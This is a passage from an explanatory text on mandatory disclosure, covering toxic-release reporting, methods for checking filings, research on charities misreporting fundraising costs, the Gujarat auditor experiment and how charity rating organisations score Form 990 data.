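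FASB allowed just over two years between issuing the rule and the start of the first financial year it covers, but some companies wanted longer. At a FASB meeting in May 2026, Boeing's director of accounting policy said the company needed a lot of time to find out what it could extract from records of individual transactions (Bloomberg Law, *Businesses Struggle With Corporate Expense Reporting Timeline*, 2026). Boeing's difficulty suggests that even a company with large accounting systems may not store its costs in the categories that a new law requires. In June the board's chair told companies to keep working towards the existing deadline (Bloomberg Law, *Accounting Leader Reiterates Corporate Expense Rules Deadline*, 2026). Deloitte's guidance, updated on 30 September 2026, gives the same dates.

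### Counting pounds of toxic chemicals

The Toxics Release Inventory measures weight instead of money. A factory normally files a separate form for each chemical it handles in large enough amounts. EPA's *1987-1996 TRI CD-ROM Manual* gives the usual thresholds as 25,000 pounds a year for a chemical the factory makes or processes and 10,000 pounds for one it uses in other ways. Both thresholds refer to the amount handled, so a factory may have to file even if almost none of the chemical escapes. The filing requirement applies only to factories with at least ten full-time employees, a minimum that the law defines in hours. The compliance publisher J. J. Keller gives the figure as 20,000 hours a year, so a factory cannot avoid filing by employing 20 people half-time.

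The Environmental Protection Agency's *Toxic Chemical Release Inventory Reporting Forms and Instructions* (2026) lists the quantities that go on the form. A factory reports air releases through a stack separately from leaks and evaporation, and also reports discharges to water and disposal on land. It reports how much of the chemical it sends to sewage works and other sites, and how much it or others recycle, treat or burn for energy. The instructions include an example of how to avoid counting the same pound twice.

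Another entry, the production ratio, is the year's output divided by the previous year's. If a factory's releases rise from 10,000 to 11,000 pounds while its production ratio is 1.25, releases per unit of output have fallen by 12 per cent. Without the ratio, a reader could not tell whether releases changed because output changed or because production became cleaner or more careless.

Dioxins are so toxic that factories report them in grams instead of pounds. Under the federal regulation, as J. J. Keller reproduces it, a factory may give a range instead of an exact figure for transfers of less than 1,000 pounds of most chemicals. It must also indicate the basis of each estimate.

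Estimates are common because the 1986 law does not require factories to install new monitors. A factory may use measurements it already collects under other laws or, if none are readily available, make a reasonable estimate. One method is to multiply output by a published average release per unit. Another, called mass balance, is to subtract the amount of a chemical the factory can account for from the amount that went in. Suppose a factory uses 50,000 pounds of solvent in a year, of which 45,000 pounds leave in its products and 3,000 in waste drums. It would report that the other 2,000 pounds evaporated. If its figure for the products is too high by 2 per cent, or 900 pounds, the true release is 2,900 pounds, 45 per cent more than the factory reported.

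Estimates make reporting affordable where meters would be expensive. Stating how each figure was obtained helps readers tell a real fall in pollution from one caused only by a new estimating technique. Factories may also correct past filings, for example when they obtain new monitoring data, according to EPA's *Toxic Chemical Release Reporting (Form R)*. Anyone comparing years therefore needs to know which version of the data they have.

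### Money or physical units

Money allows an organisation to add up unlike things, such as salaries, rent and electricity, but price changes can alter the total when the activity stays the same. Ling and Roberts give the example of a charity that delivers meals, whose programme expense ratio rises if food becomes more expensive. Suppose it spends $800,000 on programmes, including $600,000 on food, and $200,000 on everything else, a ratio of 80 per cent. If food prices rise by 25 per cent and the charity delivers the same number of meals, programme spending grows by $150,000 and the ratio rises to about 83 per cent.

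When prices fall, spending figures can hide growth in the use of a resource. A company that spends $100 million on electricity at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour uses one billion kilowatt-hours. If the price falls to 8 cents the next year and the company spends the same amount, it uses 25 per cent more electricity. Spending figures also depend on accounting estimates. A $60 million machine adds $20 million a year to expenses if the company spreads its cost over three years, but only $10 million a year over six. When a laboratory gets a resource from its parent company, the internal price may differ greatly from what an outsider would pay.

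Physical units avoid these problems but work well only when one unit is much like another. A kilowatt-hour is the same amount of energy in any factory, but the harm from a pound of solvent depends on the solvent. If a factory replaces 10,000 pounds of a mild solvent with 2,000 pounds of one that is ten times as harmful per pound, the weight of its releases falls by 80 per cent while the potential harm doubles. Computing has a similar problem, because a new chip can do much more work in an hour than an old one.

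A disclosure regime can deal with differences in quality by requiring a separate figure for each type, as the Toxics Release Inventory does for each chemical. This preserves the detail but leaves readers with a long list. The alternative is to convert every type to a common unit and add them up to get a single total, but someone must choose the conversion rates, and the total depends on them. If filers also publish the original quantities, readers can apply different rates.

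Publishing both money and quantity would let readers separate price from use. In the electricity example, they could see that spending stayed level because the price fell by a fifth while consumption rose by a quarter. They could also spot a possible error in one of the figures if the average price looked implausible. The drawback for the company is that competitors and suppliers could calculate the price it pays.

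## Checking that filings are true

Even with precise definitions, an organisation can file a false figure through dishonesty or carelessness. The table lists seven ways to check a filing, from the easiest for a dishonest filer to evade to the hardest. The order is approximate because, for example, a whistleblower can expose a fraud that every auditor missed, but only if somebody inside the organisation knows about it and is willing to speak.

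| Check | What it can reveal | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Internal consistency tests, which compare figures with one another, with earlier years and with similar filers | Typing errors, wrong totals, improbable jumps, copied figures | A false figure that fits the others |
| Certification, in which a senior officer signs for the filing's accuracy | Problems that the officer finds before signing | Mistakes the officer does not know about, and fraud by the officer |
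| Independent audit | Missing records, costs in the wrong category | Anything outside the audit's scope, or that the auditor prefers to overlook |
| Comparison with a counterparty's records, such as a supplier's | Payments that the filer left out or understated | Activity within the organisation, and collusion with the counterparty |
| Physical measurement | Estimates that differ from real quantities | The purpose of an activity, and sources without a meter |
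| Inspection | Equipment or practices that do not match the filing | What happens on other days, especially if the filer expects the visit |
| Protected whistleblowing | Deliberate deception, including forged records | Honest mistakes, and frauds that few people know about |

### Consistency tests and signatures

Software can check every filing at little cost. According to ProPublica, the EPA runs a program on Toxics Release Inventory forms to find releases that differ greatly from the previous year's and quantities that are identical for several years in a row. A Boeing factory in Portland, Oregon, reported releasing 164 pounds of chromium compounds into the air in 2015, 1,954 pounds in 2016 and 5,556 pounds in 2017. EPA staff contacted the factory and were told that the data were accurate.

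The figures were badly wrong. Boeing had counted the chromium materials it bought without subtracting the large share that stayed on its aircraft or in its pollution filters. Boeing made this error even though it had no reason to make the factory look far more dangerous than it was, and company officials must certify that they stand by the figures they file. The EPA had only asked Boeing to confirm the figures. Oregon's environmental agency, which required factories to submit their calculations and had its staff check them, had a much lower figure. Boeing agreed to correct the federal filing after reporters questioned it.

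ProPublica also tried to contact the 200 facilities that appeared to pose the greatest cancer risk. Of the 109 that responded, 29 per cent found errors in their reports. This rate cannot be generalised to all factories, because reporters had picked those with alarming figures, and a company is more willing to correct a figure that overstates its pollution than one that understates it.

Comparing many organisations' filings can reveal patterns that no single filing would show. American water systems must take costly corrective steps and notify the public if they report lead above 0.015 milligrams per litre. According to UMass Amherst, researchers found that about 3 per cent of medium-sized systems and 0.5 per cent of small ones reported lead levels rounded exactly to this federal threshold, which is unlikely to happen by chance. The clustering almost disappeared after lead contamination in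 Flint, Michigan, led to a state of emergency in 2016. The pattern suggests that some systems adjusted their readings, but it does not show which ones, because an honest reading can also fall on the threshold.

### Charities that report no fundraising costs

In 2000 the Chronicle of Philanthropy, a trade newspaper, examined 4,889 nonprofits that had each received at least $500,000 in private gifts. More than a quarter had reported zero fundraising costs on their Form 990 returns for 1996, according to Case's *Misreporting on 990s Is Poor Form for CPAs*. Many of these had spent hundreds of thousands of dollars or more on fundraising and had reported it accurately in their audited accounts. Some said their accountants had advised them to report zero.

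*Functional Expense Reporting for Nonprofits*, by Wing, Pollak and colleagues, found that 37 per cent of nonprofits with at least $50,000 in contributions reported no fundraising costs on their tax returns. The share was about a quarter among those that received between $1 million and $5 million in contributions, and nearly a fifth among those that received more. The returns were for 2000, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Study Examines Causes Behind Reporting Errors on Federal Tax Returns* (2005).

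*Expense misreporting in nonprofit organizations* (Krishnan, Yetman and Yetman, 2006) tested whether charities that reported zero fundraising expenses had done so falsely. Michelle Yetman told Poets&Quants, in *Thought Leadership at UC Davis Graduate School of Management* (2024), that the researchers searched charities' websites for signs of fundraising and obtained a sample of audited accounts, which often did report fundraising expenses. They concluded that inappropriate reporting caused at least some of the zeros, though Michelle Yetman acknowledged that misreporting is hard to prove.

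Audited accounts are useful for checking filings, but they can be wrong too. Wing and colleagues studied nine nonprofits closely. At one, a tax specialist at the audit firm prepared a return that showed no fundraising costs, although the accounts the firm had audited showed more than $500,000. Almost a year later, nobody at the charity had noticed. At another, the audited accounts showed no fundraising costs, although the charity mailed appeals and had a part-time employee who worked only on fundraising. Wing and colleagues found that auditors did not treat the division of costs among programmes, administration and fundraising as an important audit issue, and did not apply their auditing standards to Form 990. An auditor can therefore approve a charity's accounts without testing the figures that donors rely on most.

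### What the telemarketers reported

Some American states require professional fundraisers to report how much they collect for each charity and how much they keep. Keating, Parsons and Roberts (2006), in *Misreporting Fundraising*, compared these reports from eight states with the charities' Form 990 returns. Every charity in the comparison had paid for fundraising, yet 16 per cent of the returns showed no fundraising costs and a further 20 per cent appeared to understate them. The abstract of the version published later gives a much higher figure, with 74 per cent of filings failing to report telemarketing expenses properly. The estimate evidently depends on how strictly one applies the rules.

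Keating and colleagues show how a charity can omit a telemarketer's fee from its filing. In their example, a charity spends $60,000 on programmes, $10,000 on administration and $20,000 on fundraising. It then hires a telemarketer, who collects $25,000, keeps $18,750 and passes on $6,250, which the charity spends on programmes. The rules require the charity to report the full $25,000 as income and the $18,750 as a fundraising cost, which gives a programme expense ratio of 58 per cent. If it reports only the $6,250 it received, the ratio is 69 per cent.

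The telemarketers' reports also suggested that some filings were missing. In 1,024 cases, campaigns had raised at least $25,000 for a charity in one year, the level at which most charities then had to file, but the researchers found no return. Some of these charities may have been exempt. The method is also limited because the state reports identified charities by name instead of tax number, and the researchers could match only 43 per cent of their annual records to financial data.

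Charities that had to be audited were about 34 percentage points more likely to report their telemarketing income properly than others of similar size and type. In *The Effects of Governance on the Financial Reporting Quality of Nonprofit Organizations*, Yetman and Yetman (2004) also found better reporting where governance was stronger. Neither result proves that audits improve reporting, because a well-run charity may both attract more scrutiny and keep better books.

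### Innocent zeros

Charities have a motive to understate fundraising costs, because donors and rating organisations prefer charities that keep them low. But Keating and colleagues attribute the misreporting mostly to a lack of accounting skill, since small charities with simple bookkeeping were the most likely to get the figures wrong. Only three of the nine nonprofits that Wing and colleagues studied had a system for recording how staff divided their time, and only one of those used it to allocate costs.

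A zero can also be correct. A hospital may have no fundraising costs of its own if a separate foundation raises money for it and files its own Form 990. If the foundation spends $2 million to raise $20 million and gives the hospital $18 million, the $2 million appears only on the foundation's return. Allen, Corradino and McAllister (2024), in *Financially supported nonprofits and IRS Form 990 expense reporting*, found that charities supported by related organisations were more likely than other charities to report no fundraising or administrative costs. This was true both where a related organisation passed on donations and where it paid the charity's staff.

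Allen and colleagues warn researchers not to treat every zero as an error or a sign of poor reporting. The same caution applies to regulators, because an automatic penalty for zeros would punish some honest charities. Requiring charities to explain a zero, for example by naming the organisation that bore the cost, would separate legitimate zeros from doubtful ones. Consolidated returns would remove much of the ambiguity.

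### Comparing toxic releases with the air

Physical measurement provides evidence from outside the filer's books. In *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data*, De Marchi and Hamilton (2006) compared the air emissions that factories reported to the Toxics Release Inventory with concentrations at EPA monitoring stations. They used reports from factories near the stations, according to *Validity and Self-Reported Data*. If those factories had cut their releases sharply, the monitors should usually have recorded cleaner air. They found that large reported falls in emissions did not always coincide with similar falls in concentrations at the monitors.

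This comparison cannot prove that a particular factory misreported, because a monitor also picks up pollution from traffic and from factories that do not have to report, and the wind affects its readings. De Marchi and Hamilton therefore added a statistical test based on Benford's law, which describes how often each first digit appears in many sets of numbers that range widely in size. About 30 per cent of the numbers in such a set begin with 1, and fewer than 5 per cent begin with 9. People who guess or invent figures rarely reproduce this pattern. Where the share of monitor readings for a chemical fell steadily from each first digit to the next, the researchers expected the factories' reports to do the same. The reports for lead and nitric acid did not, which suggests that factories were not giving accurate estimates for these two heavily regulated chemicals.

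Benford's law cannot distinguish fraud from crude estimation, but it has been used to track changes in accuracy. In *Evidence That the Accuracy of Self-Reported Lead Emissions Data Improved*, Zahren, Iverson and colleagues (2014) applied it to lead reports from before and after a 2001 regulatory change and found that the later reports were more accurate.

Enforcement of the inventory has focused on factories that file nothing. A regulator can prove that a form is missing but struggles to prove that an estimate is false if nobody measured the true amount. A disclosure regime that accepts estimates should therefore at least require filers to keep their calculations, and should pay for measurements at a sample of sites.

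### The Gujarat audit experiment

The best evidence on how to organise audits comes from a field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, reported in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013). The researchers worked with the state's pollution regulator to change who chose industrial plants' auditors, who paid them and who checked their work. The pollution readings went to the regulator instead of the public, but the auditors faced the same conflict of interest as those who check public filings.

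Since 1996, plants with a high potential to pollute had been required to hire a private auditor, who visited three times a year and sent the regulator readings of air and water pollution. Audit teams had to be recertified every two years, a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could disqualify auditors who filed false reports. But plants and auditors told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees, about $200. Plants under the old system paid 24,000 rupees on average, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so many auditors evidently did not take all the samples.

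The experiment covered 473 plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. The researchers selected 233 of them at random for new rules in 2009 and 2010, and the other 240 kept the old system. The new rules had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
- A common pool paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
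- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20 per cent of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew the probability but not which readings the colleges would repeat.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat readings. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

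Near the end of the second year, the same colleges also repeated readings at a sample of plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. This let the researchers compare reported pollution with actual pollution in both groups.

Under the old system, auditors reported 93 per cent of plants as meeting the limit for particulates, fine solid matter in the air. About 73 per cent of reported readings were between 75 and 100 per cent of the limit. When the colleges measured the same plants, only 19 per cent of readings fell in that range and 59 per cent exceeded the limit. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29 per cent of readings as within the limits.

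The new rules cut such false reports by about 80 per cent, to roughly 5 per cent of readings. The average gap between the auditors' readings and the colleges' shrank by nearly 70 per cent. Some false reporting continued, as 39 per cent of the auditors' particulate readings still fell just below the limit, compared with 14 per cent of the repeat readings. The improvement did not come merely from better firms joining the scheme, because several audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported higher pollution at plants under the new rules than at plants under the old ones.

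The plants also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, a separate survey found that average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary) lower at plants under the new rules. For biochemical oxygen demand, a common measure of organic pollution in water, that is a fall of about 43 milligrams per litre, more than the legal limit of 30. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance.

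The estimate for actual pollution is less certain than the one for reporting. It depends partly on extremely high readings from several plants under the old system, and it falls to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations when the researchers limit the influence of those readings. The share of readings within the legal limits barely rose, because the reductions came almost entirely from the dirtiest plants.

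Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment cannot show how much each contributed. Reported pollution at plants under the new rules jumped at the start of the second year, when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus had some effect. The researchers tentatively put the extra cost at $1,300 per plant and the benefit at $7,300. They caution that the results might weaken over time, for example if the colleges began to collude with the auditors.

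### Who should choose and pay the auditor

An auditor who depends on a filer for future work has a reason to overlook its errors. In every audit market Duflo and colleagues knew of, in any industry, the audited party hired the auditor directly. After the Enron scandal, a 2002 American law created a body to oversee the auditors of public companies, but companies still chose and paid their own auditors. Three former SEC chairmen had supported making companies change auditors periodically, but Congress did not require it.

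The parts of the Gujarat scheme reinforce one another. Higher pay alone would do little, since an auditor could take the extra money and still invent readings. Repeat checks are weaker if plants still choose their auditors, because plants would continue to hire those known for leniency. Random assignment fails if the fee does not cover the work. In a permanent regime, the regulator could appoint auditors and pay them from a levy on all filers.

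Reassigning auditors every year would be wasteful for a large company, because a new auditor may need months to learn its systems. The regulator could instead appoint an auditor for a set term of several years at a fixed fee, after which the company must have a different one. Whoever repeats the checks should not compete for the original audits. In the Gujarat experiment, the colleges that made the repeat visits were not eligible to audit the plants.

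### How to draw the sample

Auditors cannot examine every record, but a fairly small random sample can detect widespread falsification. If 5 per cent of a company's cost records are false, an auditor who tests 60 records chosen at random will find at least one false record about 95 per cent of the time (1 − 0.95⁶⁰). If only 1 per cent are false, the chance falls to about 45 per cent. If the company chooses the 60 records, the chance may be close to zero.

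Simple random sampling can miss a single large falsehood, so an auditor should test all of the largest entries and a random selection of the rest. The sample must also include evidence from outside the filing, because a cost that the filer left out won't appear among the reported costs. To find omissions, the auditor can start with suppliers' invoices and look for each one in the accounts. Keating and colleagues did the same with telemarketers' reports.

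Filers should know that checks are likely but not when or where they will happen. Gujarat's auditors arranged their visits with plants in advance, so a plant could turn on its pollution controls for the day. The colleges did not give plants notice of their visits.

### Making false figures unprofitable

A filer that cares only about money will report a false figure if the gain exceeds the expected penalty, which is the penalty multiplied by the chance of having to pay it. Suppose a false figure is worth $1 million to a company, the regulator re-checks 20 per cent of filings, a re-check exposes a false figure three times out of four, and the regulator penalises half of the cases it finds. The chance of a penalty is 0.20 × 0.75 × 0.50, or 7.5 per cent. To deter the company, the penalty must exceed $1 million ÷ 0.075, or about $13.3 million. If the law caps fines at $1 million, the expected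 penalty is only $75,000, and the company can still expect to profit from the false figure.

If the regulator penalised every case it found, the necessary fine would halve to about $6.7 million. Whistleblowers can also raise the chance of detection, particularly where a company has forged the records that an auditor would examine. They need protection from dismissal and a confidential way to contact the regulator. In securities cases, an American law of 2010 also rewards them with 10 to 30 per cent of the money collected if the penalties exceed $1 million.

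Penalties in Gujarat help to explain which plants cleaned up. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in under 10 per cent of cases where inspectors found pollution less than 1.5 times the limit, but in more than 70 per cent of cases where it was above ten times the limit. If such action costs a plant $50,000 and cleaning up costs $10,000, a plant slightly over the limit faces an expected penalty of less than $5,000 and has no financial reason to change. A plant far over the limit faces an expected penalty of more than $35,000, but only if the regulator learns the true reading.

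The penalty for failing to file must be at least as heavy as the penalty for filing a false figure, or the worst offenders will not file. About 30 per cent of the Gujarat plants submitted no audit in a given year, under both the old and new rules. Duflo and colleagues found signs that, under the old rules, these included especially dirty plants.

Honest mistakes call for lighter treatment, since a heavy fine would discourage filers from admitting them. But filers can also use corrections to remove embarrassing figures. ProPublica cites an investigation that found several facilities revised their reported releases of ethylene oxide, a carcinogen, after the EPA raised its estimate of the cancer risk thirtyfold. A regime can allow corrections but keep the original figure public and require the filer to explain the change and supply the new calculation.

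## How rating organisations turn filings into scores

Most donors never open a Form 990. They are more likely to see a star, seal or letter grade from a rating organisation, a third party that turns filings or other evidence into public scores. Charity Navigator rates more than 225,000 American charities, and 8.5 million people visited its website in 2019, according to *Navigating the Notches* (Mayo, 2021).

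### From the tax authority to a star

A charity's star rating lags behind its finances. If a charity's financial year ends on 31 December 2024 and it asks for an extension, it might file in October 2025. Charity Navigator typically receives the data from the IRS three to four months later and updates its ratings about every other month, so the new rating might appear in March 2026. Most financial metrics average the latest filing with the two before it, according to Charity Navigator's *Understanding the Encompass Rating*, so the rating would reflect spending as far back as January 2022.

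To be eligible for stars, a charity must have filed at least three returns electronically in the past six years. At least two of its four most recent returns must be the standard Form 990, so charities that file only the short form are ineligible. Private foundations are also ineligible.

Charity Navigator's *Giving with Confidence* (2026) describes a new version of the method, introduced in spring 2026, that scores charities on 49 metrics in four areas. Each metric gets a score from 0 to 1, and a weighted formula combines them into a total out of 100. According to Charity Navigator, a charity needs 90 for four stars, 75 for three, 60 for two and 50 for one.

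| Area | What it covers | Main evidence | Weight before 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accountability & Finance | Governance and financial ratios | Form 990 | 32.5% |
| Impact & Measurement | Results of programmes | The charity's own data | 50% |
| Leadership & Planning | Strategy | The charity's own answers | 7.5% |
| Culture & Compensation | Fairness and workplace policies | The charity's own answers | 10% |

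The earlier weights come from Wegner CPAs' *Improving Your Charity Navigator Rating*. At that time, the last two areas had slightly different names and contents. *Gaming the System?* (2026), by the rival rating organisation CharityWatch, put the weight of Accountability & Finance at 25 per cent in March 2026.

Charity Navigator says three governance metrics count most in the accountability half of that first area: whether independent members form a majority of the board, whether anyone has diverted the charity's assets, and whether an outside accountant has examined its accounts. Other metrics cover whether the charity has policies on matters such as conflicts of interest and whistleblowing. Nearly all of this information comes from the charity's own answers on Form 990.

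Charity Navigator's *Accountability & Finance* lists four financial metrics:

- the programme expense ratio, averaged over three years
- liabilities divided by assets, from the latest year
- working capital divided by average annual spending, which shows how long the charity could operate without new income
- fundraising costs divided by contributions, averaged over three years.

The last two apply only to charities with more than $2 million in revenue that get over 40 per cent of it from donations.

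### A score for an invented charity

A small food charity spent $600,000, $750,000 and $900,000 in its last three years, of which $480,000, $555,000 and $585,000 went to programmes. Its programme expense ratio fell from 80 to 74 to 65 per cent. Its three-year ratio is $1,620,000 ÷ $2,250,000, or 72 per cent, so the charity still meets the 70 per cent threshold. Averaging limits how much one unusual year affects the score, but it also means that a real decline takes longer to show.

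The charity has low debts and an independent board, but no policy on whistleblowers or on keeping documents. Slides that Charity Navigator prepared for an accounting firm's clients include a scoring sheet from an earlier version of the method. If 70 per cent is enough for full marks on programme spending, the charity would score as follows in Accountability & Finance.

| Item | Points available | Points earned |
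|---|---|---|
| Independent board | 35 | 35 |
| Programme expense ratio | 25 | 25 |
| Liabilities compared with assets | 15 | 15 |
| Conflict-of-interest policy, board minutes and website | 15 | 15 |
| Whistleblower and document policies | 10 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 90 |

The charity also submits data on its programme, which earns 80 points for cost-effectiveness, and completes the questionnaires for the other two areas, which earn 100 each. With the weights used before 2026, its overall score is (0.325 × 90) + (0.5 × 80) + (0.075 × 100) + (0.1 × 100) = 86.75, which gives it three stars.

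If the charity had submitted only its Form 990, it would have received four stars. Wegner CPAs explain that when an area had no score, the formula redistributed its weight among the others, so the charity's overall score would have been 90. A donor who looked only at the stars would have thought better of the charity if it had withheld the additional information, whereas the unravelling argument assumes that buyers think the worst of a seller who withholds information.

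Charity Navigator now displays how many of the four areas a charity has completed and gives a "Complete Profile" banner to those that submit everything required. Charities used to get full marks in some areas just for completing a survey, but Charity Navigator's *Spring 2026 Rating Methodology Update* (2026) says that scores now depend on the quality of the response. Charities can also report the results of a programme and its cost per outcome, and must label each result as a guess, an estimate or a direct measurement. Guesses earn much less credit. The tool opened with a pilot for 500 charities.

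### Seals for disclosure

Candid, which runs the GuideStar database of nonprofits, awards seals to nonprofits that provide information about themselves. According to CharityWatch, a charity in 2023 could earn a bronze seal by giving basic details and a silver one by describing its programmes. Gold required financial figures, the board chair's name and demographic information about its leaders. Platinum required the charity to upload a strategic plan or answer questions about its goals and strategies.

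A wasteful charity can hold a platinum seal from Candid if it is open about its finances. CharityWatch found that many charities it had graded F held one. It acknowledges that Candid does not claim to measure efficiency, but argues that donors misread the seals.

### Adjusting the figures

CharityWatch analysts use audited accounts as well as tax returns, and they adjust the figures before grading a charity from A+ to F. The grade averages the results of two measures, the programme expense ratio and the cost of raising $100, according to CharityWatch's *Our Charity Rating Process*. A charity that spends $100,000 to raise $200,000 in gifts has a cost of $50 per $100. If it divided the same cost by $1 million of total revenue, including investment income, it could advertise a cost of $10 per $100.

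One adjustment removes donated goods from the programme expense ratio. CharityWatch gives the example of two charities that each receive 100,000 pills and give them all away. Each also spends $100,000 in cash, $80,000 of it on programmes. The charity that values the pills at $3 each reports a ratio of 95 per cent, while the one that values them at 10 cents reports 82 per cent. Without the pills, both ratios are 80 per cent.

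CharityWatch also takes the joint costs of appeals that include some public education out of programme spending and counts them as fundraising. Where it can, it uses consolidated accounts, so that a charity cannot look efficient by leaving its fundraising costs with a related organisation. It lowers a charity's grade if its reserves exceed three years' spending, and gives an F if they cover five years or more. These are judgements about what donors want. A donor who regards a leaflet on stroke symptoms as a real programme can use the unadjusted ratio, which CharityWatch also publishes.

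### The dispute over automated ratings

CharityWatch objects that automated ratings rely on whatever charities report. An automated system repeats errors on a tax return, gives higher scores to charities that classify costs generously, and usually covers only one legal entity at a time.

Its main example in 2026 was OUR Rescue, an anti-trafficking charity with four stars and a score of 96. The charity reported about $6.6 million in legal expenses for 2024 but left more than $4.8 million of this out of its functional expense table. Charity Navigator calculated a programme expense ratio of 69.7 per cent. CharityWatch added the missing costs to administration and removed the cost of merchandise from the table, which lowered the ratio to 61 per cent. OUR Rescue replied that the costs came from "extraordinary litigation matters" unrelated to its mission or operations. CharityWatch answered that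 a charity should not spend donations on something unrelated to its mission, and gave OUR Rescue a question mark instead of a grade.

Correcting the ratio might not have changed the star rating much. If Accountability & Finance has a weight of 25 per cent and the programme expense ratio counts for a quarter of that area, as on the older scoring sheet, the ratio determines about 6 of the 100 points. Even a zero on the ratio would then have lowered the score only from 96 to just under 90. The two organisations disagree about both the accuracy of the figures and how much efficiency should count.

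Charity Navigator defends its use of Form 990 by saying that the form is standardised, an executive signs it under oath, and charities prepare it from audited accounts. But returns can contradict those accounts, as some that reported zero for fundraising did. Charity Navigator's coverage is a better defence. CharityWatch itself calculates that spending three hours a year on each of 200,000 charities would take 288 full-time analysts. An organisation that checks accounts by hand can rate only a small fraction of charities, leaving donors to most small ones without a rating.

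Rating organisations can give the same charity very different grades. An opinion article in The Washington Times (2023) reported that five veterans' charities had four stars from Charity Navigator and an F from CharityWatch. Its author sat on the board of another rating organisation, so the five may not be typical.

### What a star is worth to a charity

Charities with more stars may attract more donations because they are better run, rather than because of the stars themselves. Mayo separated the two effects using a change in Charity Navigator's formula in June 2016, which introduced three-year averages and a measure of debt. About 27 per cent of rated charities immediately received a new star rating, with 19 per cent gaining a star and 8 per cent losing one. Since the new formula used past filings, charities could not have prepared for it.

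Mayo compared charities that rose from three stars to four with those that stayed at three, using data from 2015 to 2018. Mayo controlled for lasting differences between charities, changes that affected all charities in a given year, and each charity's net assets and fundraising. The fourth star raised contributions in the following period by 6 per cent. Rising from two stars to three raised contributions by 8 per cent.

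The results by charity size are less settled. In the 2021 draft, small charities gained 11 per cent from a fourth star, large ones 9 per cent and medium-sized ones the least. Mayo's later summary, *Charity Navigator Stars Can Boost Donations* (The Chronicle of Philanthropy, 2023), gives an average gain of about 6 per cent for either a third or a fourth star. It reports that charities with net assets above $5.6 million gained more than average, and that moving up to one or two stars had no effect.

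An earlier study by Yörük found a larger effect, 14.5 per cent for a fourth star, by comparing charities just above and below a threshold. Mayo argues that this method exaggerates the effect, because charities that push their score over a threshold may also be better at raising money.

Charities that lost a star in 2016 had no statistically significant fall in donations, possibly because existing donors do not check a rating again after their first gift. Mayo could not test this because the data do not identify individual donors.

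### How charities respond to star thresholds

The incentive to improve is strongest just below a threshold. Under the formula that Mayo studied, a charity had one score for financial health, *F*, and another for accountability and transparency, *A*. Its overall score was

100 − √(((100 − *F*)² + (100 − *A*)²) ÷ 2).

A charity with *F* = 85 and *A* = 97 scored 89.2 and received three stars. With *F* raised to 87, it scored 90.6 and received four. In Mayo's data, crossing a threshold was associated with an increase in contributions of almost 8 per cent, compared with 0.8 per cent for gaining a point without crossing one. Unlike the estimates from the 2016 change, these two figures may reflect the influence of good management.

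Mayo used ratings of about 9,000 charities a year, published from 2002 to 2019, to look for unusual numbers of charities just above each threshold. Researchers used the same approach to find European firms just below the size limits for filing. Charities close to a threshold scored about 2 points higher than they would have under a rating without thresholds. A charity would have to halve its administrative spending to gain that much from administrative cuts alone, and administration averaged only 8 per cent of rated charities' spending.

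Charities reported lower spending on administration and fundraising. Part of the change was real, but Mayo found that some charities had reclassified administrative costs as programme costs. Charities near a threshold therefore respond strongly to a star system, sometimes by misreporting, while the rest respond little. A continuous score would give every charity a weaker incentive.

*Charitable ratings and financial reporting quality* (Ling and Neely, 2013) found that highly rated human-service charities were more likely to understate fundraising costs and overstate their programme expense ratios. Ling and Neely concluded that these charities appeared to be using their discretion over accounting to look better. This does not prove that ratings cause misreporting, because a charity that understates its fundraising costs for any reason, including poor bookkeeping, will get a higher rating from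 a formula that uses those costs. But a high rating is weaker evidence of efficiency than it appears, since a charity can earn one through errors in its favour as well as through efficiency.

### The argument over overhead

Overhead is a charity's spending on administration and fundraising. Rating charities on low overhead assumes that money spent outside programmes does less good, but a charity also needs accountants, computers and trained managers. In *The Nonprofit Starvation Cycle*, published in 2009, Gregory and Howard describe how pressure to cut these costs can build up:

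1. Funders expect unrealistically low overhead.
2. Charities spend too little on staff and systems, and report even less than they spend.
3. The low figures confirm the funders' expectations, and the pressure grows.

Gregory and Howard cite a study of four nonprofits that reported overhead of 13 to 22 per cent of their spending, when the true figures were 17 to 35 per cent. Four organisations are too few to establish how common this underreporting is. On their account, comparing a charity with its peers may not help donors, because the peers' figures may also be too low.

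The heads of Charity Navigator, GuideStar and a third rater, the BBB Wise Giving Alliance, accepted much of this criticism in 2013, when they published an open letter urging donors not to judge charities by overhead alone. Charity Navigator's formula changed more slowly. Under the version introduced in 2016, a food bank still had to devote at least 92 per cent of its spending to programmes to get full marks for that ratio, and a museum 83 per cent. The formula also scored administration and fundraising separately, so overhead counted more than once.

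Charity Navigator has since dropped those two ratios from its financial metrics. It explained its lower passing threshold for programme spending, now 70 per cent, by citing evidence that higher spending does not always lead to better results. A charity at 68 per cent may still be tempted to reclassify some costs. Under the rules before 2026, a charity whose programme spending ratio was below 50 per cent received no points for any financial metric.

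CharityWatch opposes playing down overhead. It calculates that if all American charities had spent 40 to 65 per cent of donations on overhead in 2019, they would have used $180 billion to $292.5 billion of the roughly $450 billion given that year. It also argues that many donors would refuse to give if charities were open about such costs. The calculation describes an extreme case, since overhead averages about 15 per cent at the charities in Mayo's data. The argument about donors is stronger, because a donor can reasonably want to know where the money goes even if the ratio is a poor guide to results.

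Results would be a better measure than either high or low overhead, but they can be distorted too. Mayo warns that charities may shift towards activities whose results are easy to measure. For example, a charity could report a lower cost per meal by giving more meals to people who live near its kitchen and fewer to people in remote villages.

### Why ratings of companies disagree

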